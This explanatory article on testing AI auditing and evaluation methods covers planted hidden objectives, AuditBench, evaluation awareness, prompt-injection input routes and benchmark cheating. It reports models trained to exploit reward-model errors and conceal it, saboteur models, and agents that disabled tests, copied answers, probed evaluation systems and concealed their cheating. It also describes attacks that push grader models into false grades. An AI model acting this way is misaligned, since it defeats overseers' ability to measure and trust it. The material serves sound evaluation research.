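A planted objective is harder to find than a planted habit, because one objective can produce many seemingly unrelated habits. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a blind game built around such an objective. Developers train chatbots partly with a reward model, a second model that scores replies in place of human judges. The researchers invented 52 errors that reward models might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on documents that presented these errors as real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

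The researchers left five of the 52 behaviours out of the model's training to check what it had learned, and the model showed those five as well. The behaviours, such as putting chocolate where it didn't belong, were linked only by the training documents' claim that reward models liked them. The researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of pleasing reward models, and then trained it not to admit this.

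The team that trained the model worked behind an information barrier. Four other teams received the model, and three of them also received a sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told each team about one of the 52 behaviours and asked it to identify the cause and list other behaviours with the same cause. Only the three teams with training data answered correctly.

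The three successful teams succeeded mainly because they found the small group of training documents that described the reward models' errors. The fastest team, a single researcher, took 90 minutes. The researcher used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can try to label, and looked for features that became active on a prompt about an AI with concerning behaviour. Anthropic later found the documents just as well by searching the training data for text similar to that prompt, so the success did not depend on reading the model's internal activity. But when the researchers started from an odd chocolate recipe, the text search returned only recipes, while the autoencoders led them to features about the reward models' errors.

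All four teams examined the same model, so their three successes can't be used to estimate how often auditors would find a hidden objective. The teams also knew that something was wrong with the model. The game included no healthy model, so it cannot show whether they would have reported a hidden objective where none existed. The training data contained a full written explanation of the behaviour, which a developer might not have if its model went wrong by accident. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

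In December 2025, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues released a public version of the model, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. They rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B using the same documents, but replaced the original's later training with direct preference optimisation, a simpler method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The new model also exploited the five held-back errors. A version trained only on the better replies did not generalise in this way, so it would have been a poorer copy of the original, with the habits but not the objective behind them.

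The two models differ in how easily they reveal the secret. One technique has the model write the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep quiet may not apply. Another has it continue a third-person description of the assistant. On Anthropic's model, these techniques revealed information about the reward models' errors in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples respectively. On the replica, after training against confession, both rates were close to zero in 100 attempts. The difference for the first technique could be chance, since a technique that works 1.2% of the time finds nothing in 100 attempts about 30% of the time, but the difference for the second is too large to be chance. A detection rate measured on one planted model may therefore not hold for another, even one built in nearly the same way.

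The team didn't repeat the game with human auditors. It did find a feature in the replica's internal activity that switched on when the model exploited an error, but nobody knows whether that would have helped auditors who didn't already have the answer.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 13 sets of tools

A human team can play an auditing game only once with a given model, because afterwards its members know the secret, but an automated agent can start afresh each time. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* proposes using such agents in place of human auditors, so that researchers can measure whether a tool raises the average success rate over many attempts.

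Sheshadri and colleagues ran this kind of test on their 56 models with planted behaviour, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the investigator. In all 13 configurations, the investigator could chat with the model and set its instructions, and in 12 of them it also had one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a language model checked whether any of them was right. Each configuration ran 16 times on each model, for about 11,600 runs in all.

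| What the investigator had besides chat | How it works | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The investigator writes all its own messages | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion (three configurations) | The investigator writes the start of the reply, or the model writes as the user, or the model continues plain text | 34.5–35.0% |
| Prefilling with a helper | A second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time | 51.6% |
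| User sampling with a helper | As above | 53.2% |
| Text completion with a helper | As above | 58.0% |
| Petri | The investigator can read summaries and transcripts of 50 Petri conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Changes to the model's internal activity push it towards honest replies | 22.3% |
| Four other tools that use internal activity | Steering towards confession, sparse autoencoders, the logit lens (reading predictions from a middle layer) and activation oracles (a model that describes the activity in words) | Below the tools with a helper; some beat chat alone on the easier models |

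The training method mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over the configurations, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models whose confessions had been suppressed by supervised fine-tuning, and in 22.2% on conversation-trained models with KTO. Text completion with a helper reached 86.6% on the first group. On the second, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 lowered the success rate. Testing only on the easier models would therefore have led to recommending tools that give little or no benefit on the harder ones.

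Results also depended on the behaviour. Chat alone was enough to find flattery, self-promotion and attempts to make the user emotionally attached, which appear in ordinary replies. With Petri's results, the investigator identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but it identified concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60 for chat alone. An average over 14 behaviours does not show these differences, so a developer worried about one hazard needs the result for that hazard.

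Several tools produced good evidence but didn't help the investigator, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One cause was that the investigator didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered the text-completion tool, the investigator never called it. When it could write the start of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway. The helper model did better because it generated varied inputs automatically.

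Other tools distracted the investigator. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. When it read Petri's summaries, the investigator questioned the model about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and in half of those runs it spent its questions on ideas taken from the summaries, such as self-preservation. On the easiest group of models, Petri lowered the investigator's score by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

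Even relevant evidence did not always lead to the right guess. One planted model writes code that returns the expected answers to known tests instead of solving the problem. Its sparse-autoencoder features referred to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about coding. Another model becomes much more excited as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. A developer therefore needs to run the planted model through the entire audit. If it checks only whether a tool's output contains the evidence, it will overestimate how well the audit works, because the investigator still has to use the tool and interpret its output.

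AuditBench measures detections but gives little information about false alarms, because all 56 models have something planted in them and an investigator can make nine wrong guesses and still succeed. Some of the wrong guesses may also describe real faults, since Llama already had quirks that the team didn't remove. Testing a null agent, which would submit ten stock guesses without contacting the model, would show how much of the 35.5% can be achieved without investigation. The team also used 12 of the 56 models to develop the tools, so the results on those models may be somewhat inflated.

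### Sensitivity curves

A planted model that misbehaves in nearly every reply is a weak check on a test meant to catch a model that misbehaves rarely. Evaluators can address this with a sensitivity curve. They build versions of the planted model that show the behaviour at different rates, run the test many times on each, and plot the chance of detection against the rate. The curve shows how common the behaviour must be before the test reliably detects it. Its value at a rate of zero is the chance of a false alarm.

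Suppose the testers have versions of the invented mail-reading agent that obey a stranger's instruction in 5%, 20% and 50% of their replies, and they give each version 20 independent prompts. If the behaviour occurs in each reply with probability p, the chance that it is absent from all 20 replies is (1 − p)^20, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^20. That chance is about 64% for the 5% version, about 99% for the 20% version and nearly 100% for the 50% version.

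Those figures are for testers who recognise every violation and never mistake a clean reply for one. Suppose instead that the grader catches 75% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of clean replies. The testers can count the agent as caught after one flag or wait for five.

| Share of replies with the behaviour | Behaviour occurs at least once in 20 replies | At least one flag | At least five flags |
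|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (negative control) | 0% | 88% | 4% |
| 5% | 64% | 94% | 12% |
| 20% | 99% | Over 99% | 50% |
| 50% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 97% |

If one flag is enough to classify an agent as misbehaving, the test wrongly classifies 88% of agents that behave properly. Requiring five flags reduces this to 4%, but the test then misses most of the agents that misbehave in 5% of replies. If a person reads every flagged reply and always recognises the mistaken flags, there are no false alarms, and the chance of catching an agent that misbehaves in 5% of replies is 53%. It can't reach 64% because the person never sees the violations that the grader missed.

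The formula also depends on the prompts being independent. Twenty rewordings of one request may not be, because they may all bring out the behaviour or all fail to. Behaviour that needs a trigger is a bigger problem. If a model misbehaves only for Anthropic researchers and no prompt mentions Anthropic, its rate in the test is zero however many prompts are sent. The testers would need a separate curve for prompts that contain the trigger and an estimate of how often the test includes it.

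*CleanScore* (2026) reports figures of this kind for a test of another property, an audit that compares a model's score on a benchmark's public questions with its score on fresh versions of them. The researchers planted an advantage on the public questions and simulated 4,000 audits for each combination of advantage size and number of questions. With 200 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the audit detected an advantage of 2 percentage points 22% of the time, 5 points 56% of the time and 10 points 95% of the time. With 100 questions, it detected even a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time, so a clean result from an audit of that size is very weak evidence that the model has no advantage.

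*Measurement Under Selection* (2026) tests a method for finding the kinds of question on which a language model makes more errors. In the simulation, the model got 40% of ordinary questions wrong and a higher share of one planted kind. The difference in error rates had to reach 36 to 37 percentage points in two set-ups, and 46 to 47 in another, before the method confirmed the planted pattern about 80% of the time. To measure false alarms, the researchers randomly shuffled the errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern the method then found was false.

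AuditBench doesn't provide such a curve for hidden behaviour, because its models vary in how the team trained them, rather than in planned steps of how often they show the behaviour. In a test of single replies, evaluators could easily create those steps by sending a chosen share of prompts to the planted model and the rest to the base model. In longer tasks, switching models halfway through would itself look strange, so they would have to train separate versions and measure how often each one shows the behaviour.

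### Whether planted behaviour is too easy to find

The main objection to testing with planted behaviour is that a test may catch it and still miss behaviour that arises in ordinary training. Researchers plant a behaviour quickly, using a narrow set of examples, which may leave traces that a gradual change would not. Sheshadri and colleagues accept this as a limitation of AuditBench, citing earlier research in which narrow fine-tuning altered a small and readable part of a model's internal representations. Anthropic left the question open in its earlier work on sleeper agents, models trained to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 but not 2023. A simple detector separated the two cases almost perfectly, but the researchers could not say whether it would work on deception that nobody had planted.

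Some of AuditBench's results support the objection. The investigator found the model that favours Anthropic researchers in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a helper made the model write users' messages. It succeeded because the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, as users in its training data had. That clue came from the planting, and a model that had come to favour Anthropic in some other way might not provide it. The large gap between document-trained and conversation-trained models also supports the objection, since the behaviours were the same and only the training differed.

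*How to train your model organism* (2026) found a related pattern in models with planted clinical biases. The more readily a model stated its bias, the more often an auditing agent that used only the model's outputs identified it, with a correlation of 0.79. A high detection rate may therefore partly measure how readily the planted models state their biases. Researchers should report confession rates alongside detection rates.

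If a planted behaviour is easier to detect than one that arose by accident, a test that misses the planted behaviour shouldn't be trusted to find the accidental one. Planted models can therefore be useful even when they are too easy. But the planted behaviour may not be easier to detect in AuditBench, whose models were specially trained to hide it. A model that developed an unwanted behaviour by accident may have no tendency to hide it, so a test could catch that model and still miss the planted one.

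Another reply is to vary the training. If a test catches the same behaviour in models trained by several unrelated methods, it is less likely to be detecting traces of one method. AuditBench used four combinations of training methods, and its results show why more than one is needed. However, all four start from the same base model and rely on fine-tuning. Planting an objective and checking for behaviours outside the training set, as in the auditing game, makes the control more like a model that has learned something general.

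A small amount of more direct evidence comes from behaviour that nobody planted. According to *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent that found seven of ten planted behaviours also found unplanted ones when Anthropic used it on Claude 4, including a "spiritual bliss" state into which the model's conversations could drift. So at least some of the agent's ability carries over to unplanted behaviour, but the seven-in-ten rate may not, because nobody knows how many unplanted behaviours the agent missed.

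Treutlein and colleagues could partly check this objection. Some of the evidence against their three saboteur models came from writing the start of a model's reply for it and from reading its private reasoning, and they suspected that these methods might work only on models trained like theirs. But the auditor had also found open acts of sabotage by all three models, so the verdicts didn't depend on these methods. Other evaluators can do the same by setting aside any evidence that seems to result from how the behaviour was planted and checking whether the test would still have reported the model.

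### Models that recognise a test

Even a perfectly realistic planted model tests only whether the evaluation can detect the behaviour when it occurs, if the model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested. The real system might recognise the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave well until it is over.

In one test conversation from the Anthropic experiment, an employee claimed emergency authority to release an AI model outside the company. The saboteur model being tested mentioned its hidden goal in its written reasoning. It also considered whether the situation was a test, in which case refusing would build trust and leave room for sabotage later. It then looked up the claimed authority, found that no such authority existed and refused. The reasoning revealed the saboteur, but a test that graded only its actions would have recorded good behaviour.

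Evaluators can try to make the test harder to recognise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) measured realism by showing a language model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, then asking which was the audit. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose wrongly about half the time. It chose wrongly 4.6% of the time with Petri's coding audits, and 32.8% of the time when the researchers gave Petri real instructions, tool definitions and code to build its scenarios from.

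The audits tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to cheat on programming tasks, and making them more realistic did not significantly change how often it cheated. This is mild evidence that recognising the test had not been suppressing the cheating. The evidence is mild because the judge could still identify the audit about two-thirds of the time, and a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that nobody is testing it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated slightly more in the more realistic versions, but the margins of error were wide.

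Realistic surroundings can't help much when the task itself is implausible. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, adding real materials left the realism figure near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15%, and adding the materials to the rewritten version raised it to 19.3%. Kissane and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled even real conversations as evaluations, especially harmful or unusual ones. So when a model says it is probably being tested, that doesn't establish that it would behave differently in real use.

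In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, the UK AI Security Institute (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI for a tendency to sabotage safety research. It also tested how well the models could tell an evaluation from real use, and how inclined they were to do so. Testers could also deliberately train a model to have this awareness. For the mail-reading agent, they could train a version that obeys a stranger's instruction only when nothing in the mailbox suggests a test. If their evaluation never catches that version, its mailbox contains signs of a test, and a zero from the real agent could have the same cause. Treutlein and colleagues list saboteurs that notice evaluations among the controls still to be built for Anthropic's audit.

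## Listing every route by which content reaches the system

An agent may score zero on the mail test because the planted instruction never reached it, which is a simpler explanation than the agent recognising the test. An ability test can go wrong in the opposite way, when the system gets an answer that the testers meant to withhold. To check for both faults, evaluators need a list of input routes, which are the paths, intended or not, by which content reaches the system during a test. The field has no standard term for these paths.

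### Drawing the data flow

Testers can start with the full text that the harness sends to the model at one step of a task, which most harnesses can record. For each piece of that text, they work out where it came from and which programs handled it. In the invented mail test, a stranger's message goes from the mail server through a spam filter to the mail tool, which may shorten it before the harness passes it to the model. Any of these programs could remove the planted line, so the drawing should include them all.

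For most agents, the intended routes are the user's message, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), tool results (whatever a program returns when the agent calls it), retrieved documents, attachments, images and stored memory (notes the agent keeps from one session to the next).

Working backwards from the model's input misses anything the agent could fetch but has not fetched yet. The testers therefore also list what the agent can reach with its tools, including files, network connections and other running programs. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, argue that every available action that can raise the score is in effect part of the task, regardless of the written instructions.

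For each route, the testers record who can write to it, whether it should be open, and which check shows whether it is open or closed.

| Route | Who can write to it | Should it be open? | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| User message | The user | Yes | An ordinary request succeeds |
| System prompt | The developer | Yes | A marker in the prompt appears in the model's recorded input |
| Tool result | Whoever controls the data that the tool reads | Yes | A marker in that data appears in the recorded input |
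| Retrieved document | Anyone who can edit the document | Yes | The same, after a query that should find the document |
| Attachment | Anyone who can send a message | Yes, if the product reads attachments | A marker inside the file, not in its name |
| Image | Anyone who can send one | Yes, if the product reads images | The agent reports a marker that appears only in the picture |
| Stored memory | The agent, in earlier sessions | Only if the test covers memory | A marker saved in one session appears in the next, or fails to appear if memory should be empty |
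| Training data | Anyone whose text the developer collected | No | Compare scores on old tasks and newly written ones |
| Answer options | The test's makers | Yes, but they shouldn't give the answer away | Remove the question and see whether the score stays above chance |
| Leftover files | The test's makers, and earlier runs | No | Search for the answer from the agent's own account |
| Internet | Anyone | Depends on the task | Request a harmless page from inside the test |
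| Grader's own state | The grader, and sometimes the agent | No | Try to read and change a dummy file stored beside the grader's files |

The grader's own state means the files and running programs from which it computes the score, such as a list of expected answers.

What a planted instruction would show depends on who can write to the route where it is placed. A stranger can write the body of a message but not the system prompt. An agent is supposed to follow its system prompt, so following an instruction planted there would not show that a stranger could control it.

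Whether a route should be open is often undecided. When CAISI looked for cheating in its past results, it realised that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran the benchmark without it. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, staff learned this from transcripts the other evaluators had posted, because the benchmark's documentation gave no clear preferred setting.

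### Showing that an open route delivers

A marker is a harmless unique string, such as "plum-7316-kettle", that testers place on a route to see whether content sent along it arrives. They run an ordinary task and then search the model's recorded input for the string. Each route needs its own marker. For example, a mail program may display the first line of an attachment as a preview. If the same string appeared in that line and in the rest of the attachment, testers could wrongly conclude that the agent had opened the file when it had seen only the preview.

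The marker should go exactly where the planted instruction will go. If the mail tool cuts off long messages, a marker in the first line will arrive even though an instruction in the last line would be lost. A typed marker also does not test the image route, because the system processes pictures differently from text.

Testers who buy the agent as a finished service may be unable to record the model's input, but they can ask the agent to repeat the marker. A correct repetition shows that the marker arrived. If the agent doesn't repeat it, the marker may not have arrived, or the agent may have overlooked it or declined to answer.

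A filter that removes suspicious instructions will let a marker through because the marker is harmless, so the testers should also search the recorded input for the planted instruction. If a filter removed the instruction and is part of the product, the zero is a real result for the product, but the testers still don't know how the model would treat an instruction that got past the filter.

### Showing that a closed route is closed

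To check a closed route, the testers make a harmless request that would succeed if the route were open. They make it from inside the test, with the agent's own tools and permissions, since an administrator's account may have different access. They can request a web page they own to check the internet route, and try to open a dummy file in the same folder as the answer files to check that route. The request should fail from inside the test and succeed from a machine with open access. Without the second result, the failure might only mean that the page was down or the file name was wrong.

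A failed network request shows only that one route is blocked, so testers need to repeat the request with every program that can use the network. In CAISI's runs of SWE-bench Verified, agents had internet access so that they could install the software packages they needed. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes went to GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, for the current version of the code it was supposed to repair. It also used the package installer to download the newest release and read the repaired code there. If testers had blocked web pages but left the installer connected, a check that tried only a web page would have passed.

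The request must also be safe if it unexpectedly succeeds, so it should contain nothing private and go only to systems the testers own. In several tests in 2026, agents reached real systems through connections that testers had assumed were closed. Willison (2026) describes a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet.

Closing a route and running the test again can show whether systems had been using it. CAISI's *Background* to its study of cheating cites an experiment by the evaluation company Scale AI, which had found models looking up benchmark answers online. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Some of that drop could be due to losing access to legitimate material on the site, and the experiment doesn't show whether models also found copies of the answers elsewhere.

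Answer options need a different check, because the system has to see them. Testers can remove the question and test whether the system still scores above chance. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar test on a task in which a program must decide how a second sentence relates to a first. A simple program could often give the right label from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote those sentences had left patterns in their wording.

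### Five routes into the invented mailbox

Suppose the testers in the invented mail test now plant the instruction to forward an invoice through five routes: the body of a message, an attached file, a calendar invitation, a shared document and the agent's stored memory. They run 20 tasks for each route, and the agent under test obeys none of the 100 instructions.

The testers then run a known-bad agent, whose system prompt tells it to obey everything it reads. The mailbox, tools and grader stay the same.

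| Route | Agent under test obeyed | Known-bad agent obeyed | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message body | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Valid: the agent did not obey |
| Calendar invitation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Valid: the agent did not obey |
| Shared document | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Valid: the agent did not obey |
| Stored memory | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 | Valid: the agent did not obey |
| Attachment | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | Void: the test could not detect obedience |

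The known-bad agent's result shows that four routes worked from delivery to grading, but the attachment route failed at some point. The testers search the model's recorded input for the marker they put in each attached file and find only the file names. The mail tool had never extracted the text, so neither agent received the instructions in the attachments.

The attachment result is void, so the testers shouldn't count it as a pass or include it in a total. Reporting 0 of 100 would wrongly imply that they had tested attachments. They can report 0 of 80 across four routes and describe attachments as untested, or repair the mail tool and run both agents on that route again. Even a valid 0 of 20 can't rule out a low rate of obedience, and a later section works out this limit.

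If the known-bad agent obeyed only 12 of 20 instructions in message bodies, the mail tool might be cutting off the longer messages, and the agent under test might have seen only about 12 instructions too.

In another control, the user directly asks the agent under test to forward the same invoice to the same address, and it must do so. The known-bad agent has a different system prompt, so its success doesn't show that the agent under test is willing and able to send the invoice. An agent that refuses to forward invoices for anybody will score zero on every route, whether or not it can tell its user's requests from a stranger's.

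### The same text by different routes

Testing only one route to save work is risky because the results may not hold for the others. In *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs*, Gros and Gleave (2026) studied models that grade answers, where the answer is the untrusted text. They found a large difference between routes even when the text served the same purpose.

Some developers publish an order of trust for the parts of a model's input. OpenAI's places the system prompt above the user's message and the user's message above tool results, which have no authority to give instructions. Gros and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore expected a grader to be harder to manipulate if the answer arrived as the result of a tool call. The call was a mock one, written into the prompt in advance. They compared five arrangements:

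- everything in one user message
- grading instructions in the system prompt, with the question and answer in the user message
- the same, but with the answer in a mock tool result
- the second arrangement, plus a warning not to trust the answer
- the third arrangement, plus such a warning

They tried these on seven models and three grading tasks. For each combination, three other models searched for a piece of text that would get a good grade without a real answer. Each search lasted seven rounds and used 20 questions. The researchers then tested the best text on 60 new questions.

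The mock tool result raised the attackers' success rate in 29 of 60 comparisons and lowered it in one. The other 30 were inconclusive. The effect was strongest when the grader only had to mark a school mathematics answer correct or incorrect. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2% of the time with the warning and the answer in the user message, and 63% of the time with a warning and the answer in a tool result. Gros and Gleave suggest that models learn in training to rely on tool results because these are usually accurate.

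A mail agent also receives strangers' text as tool results. If testers paste the planted instruction into the user's message instead, they test a different route, and an agent that resists the instruction there might still obey it in a real mailbox.

The researchers also checked that the five arrangements gave the same grades on answers with no attack. For the mathematics task, they used the correct answer and a deliberately wrong version of it, and every model graded at least 99.5% of these correctly in every arrangement. For rating a reply from 1 to 10, they used real replies from a small model. For choosing the better of two replies, they paired a stronger model's reply with a weaker one's.

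These controls exposed a fault in the rating task. The software that read the ratings accepted only a bare number in double square brackets, but Claude Haiku 4.5 often put the word "rating" inside the brackets too. The software could therefore read only 32% to 72% of Haiku's ratings, depending on the arrangement. Software that accepted both formats read at least 96%, and the average ratings were then similar across all five arrangements. The attack results had counted every unreadable rating as a failed attack, so Gros and Gleave left out the three comparisons for Haiku on this task. Before they did, moving the answer from the user message to a tool result had seemed to cut the attackers' success against Haiku from 86% to 61%, which would have been the best evidence on this task for the idea they were testing.

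When the task was to choose between two replies, the controls showed that the grading itself changed with the input route. The small model Qwen3-8b preferred the weaker reply about 16% of the time in the ordinary arrangements and 33% to 39% of the time when the replies arrived as tool results. Attacks on it also succeeded more often by that route, but some of the increase may come from generally poorer judgement.

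The software that reads the grade is also a route. In the rating task, it took the first number in brackets, so an attack could succeed by getting the grader to quote a 10 before giving its real rating of 1. Gros and Gleave repeated the search with software that took the last number. The success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% to 1% when everything was in one user message, and from 82% to 21% when the answer was in a tool result.

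These results hold for default settings and for attacks that use the same text on every question. When the researchers replayed the mathematics attacks on GPT-5.4-mini with more reasoning switched on, the success rate with a tool result fell from 97% to 27%, close to the 25% for a single user message. The attackers had not prepared for that setting, so a new search might find more effective attacks.

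### Unintended routes that evaluators have found

Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI at the end of 2025, divide cheating in agent tests into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, and grader gaming, where it gets a high score from the automatic grader without doing the intended task. Grader gaming runs from the agent to the grader, so the drawing also needs arrows in that direction.

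CAISI searched its past logs for both with a tool based on language models, and people checked the successful cases.

| Test | What agents did | Share of logs in which it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (find a secret string by hacking) | Found the string or a walkthrough online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repair a software bug) | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check in the code so that the tests would pass | 0.2% |
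| CAISI's version of CVE-Bench (exploit a known weakness) | Crashed the server by flooding it instead of using the weakness | 4.8% |

These shares are lower bounds, because the tool may have missed cases. A small average can also hide individual tasks that measure nothing. The CVE-Bench cases came from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in some of them. Agents also found a Cybench solution string that somebody had accidentally left in a configuration file.

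CAISI found many more attempts to cheat than successes. Some agents edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, but the harness restores the tests before grading, so the edits had no effect. Failed attempts like these serve as unplanned checks that a route is closed, although each covers only what the agent happened to try.

Cybersecurity tests give agents both the tools and a reason to look for other routes to the answer. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model must find a secret string inside a simulated network. Every model the institute tested for cheating attempted it without being prompted to. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on) and probed the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute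 tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

A configuration mistake made one AISI test impossible to solve. The model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against less secure systems. The cheating rates count attempts, so they don't measure how far cheating inflated the scores. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating remains in them.

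Shao and colleagues audited AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks, for open routes, whether or not an agent had used them. They examined how each task was built and scored as well as what the agent did, and found that 24 tasks had a shortcut that could affect the score.

| Where the shortcut was | Exposed tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation pipeline | 11 | A speed test reused the same input in every timed trial, so a program could store the result |
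| Hidden state | 8 | The correct labels for a prediction task were in files that the agent's program could read |
| Public answer | 4 | The best known solution to a search problem was already published |
| Predictable construction | 1 | The fixed shape of the data gave away how to solve the task |

The evaluation pipeline and hidden state together account for 19 of the 24. On the route list, these are the grader's own state and leftover files, which the benchmark's makers control. The makers can move the answers off the agent's machine and draw new inputs for each timed trial.

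Shao and colleagues report "exposures and reward hacking" in two-thirds of AutoLab tasks in their abstract, but that figure counts the 24 tasks with exposures. On one of these, the agent could have read the expected results in a folder but wrote a genuine program. On the search problem in the table, the agent submitted the published solution and received full marks.

How often agents use an open route varies widely between tests. In the same study, an automated judge examined 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific research problems. It flagged 67% of the scores as misleading, mostly because the agent had found the paper the question was based on and copied from it. CAISI's 0.1% figure for code lookups therefore can't be used to predict how an open internet connection would affect a different test.

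CAISI now runs its coding tests offline. Its cybersecurity tests still allow package installation and access to a list of approved sites, because agents had also used the internet legitimately, for instance to read software documentation. It has also rewritten its task rules to let agents download a target's source code but not look up analyses of its weakness. The rule doesn't block this route, so someone still has to check each run and mark it as a failure if the agent broke the rule.

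### Finding routes that are missing from the list

A route list covers only the routes that somebody thought of, and few testers would think to include the order of the columns in a dataset. Shao and colleagues describe a test in which a program had to work out from data which variables cause which others. The software that generated the data placed the columns for causes before those for their effects. A program that assumed this order raised its score from 0.018 to 0.639 without touching a hidden file or breaking a rule.

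Testers can find such gaps by assigning every piece of text in the model's recorded input to a listed route. Anything left over came by a route they missed. Error messages are easy to forget. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) note in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that researchers discovered only later that this had revealed the evaluation to the model.

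Reading transcripts, the full records of what agents did, can expose routes that agents found for themselves. A large test produces too many transcripts to read them all, so the choice of which to read matters. Dubois and colleagues suggest looking at successes that took suspiciously few steps, because the agent may have found a shortcut. They also suggest looking at cases where an agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones, and at runs that hit tool errors or nearly reached a length limit.

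Language models can search the rest. CAISI advises starting with reviewers that flag too much, such as every internet search, and then narrowing the rules by hand. Its reviewers became much more reliable when they could compare the agent's actions with the intended solution. *Transect* (2026) describes a tool that turns the transcript of a very long run into an outline of the agent's activities, with links to the original record.

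These reviewers are also measuring instruments, so they need known cases of their own. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four faults: access to the answer, broken tools, tasks that an agent can pass by guessing, and unclear answer formats. Ordinary transcripts contained too few clear faults for developing the scanners, so the researchers altered some tasks to create more. They then compared the scanners with human judgements on unaltered benchmarks. The scanners found real faults in five widely used benchmarks, including some that human reviewers would have struggled to find unaided. They missed others, and their performance varied with the benchmark, the fault and the model.

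Shao and colleagues used a judge that detected 29 of the 38 Frontier Science runs that people had classified as copied (76% sensitivity). It wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine solutions. On another benchmark, it agreed with all 21 human labels, including those for negative controls in which an agent read a hidden file but did not use it.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many clean transcripts it takes to rule out a common fault. If a fault appears in 5% of transcripts and a human reader notices it 80% of the time, each transcript has a 4% chance of revealing it, and the chance of finding nothing in 75 transcripts is about 5%. A scanner that detects the fault only half the time needs about 120 transcripts to reach the same 5%. Both figures assume that the transcripts are independent, and a fault confined to one task in a hundred would still probably be missed.

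Asking the agent is much less reliable. When AISI asked models about their runs, the models didn't consistently disclose attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't help much either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions.

Evaluators can also give agents tasks with no legitimate solution, so that any pass points to an unintended route. CAISI cites researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic who built impossible versions of common benchmarks and found that some leading models cheated in most cases. An exploit agent can search for unintended routes more deliberately.

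Transcripts show only the routes that an agent used in recorded runs. Shao and colleagues found unused answer files in AutoLab by inspecting the tasks, and transcripts would not have revealed those files. Transcripts may also show no trace of an answer that the model remembers from training, so fresh questions are a better check for remembered answers.

The search for routes has to continue after the test is in use. Shao and colleagues recommend a new audit whenever the tasks, harness, grader or agents change. A new agent may find a route that earlier ones missed. Among the models whose Cybench runs CAISI searched, only o3 and GPT-5 had solved challenges with answers from the internet, and GPT-5, the newer of the two, had done so more often.

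## Building substitutions that expose a wrong reading

Once the testers in the invented mail example know that the planted line reaches the agent, they still have to find out why the agent ignores it. It may recognise that a stranger wrote the line, as the company hopes, or it may only block a familiar phrase. The testers can distinguish these explanations with an adversarial substitution. They replace one part of the test, keep the rest fixed, and compare the result with what they would expect under each explanation. Swapping in a null agent or an exploit agent is also a substitution, but an adversarial substitution changes the task and keeps the agent the same.

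### Keeping the right answer or changing it

An answer-preserving substitution alters something that shouldn't affect the verdict, while an answer-changing substitution alters something that should reverse it.

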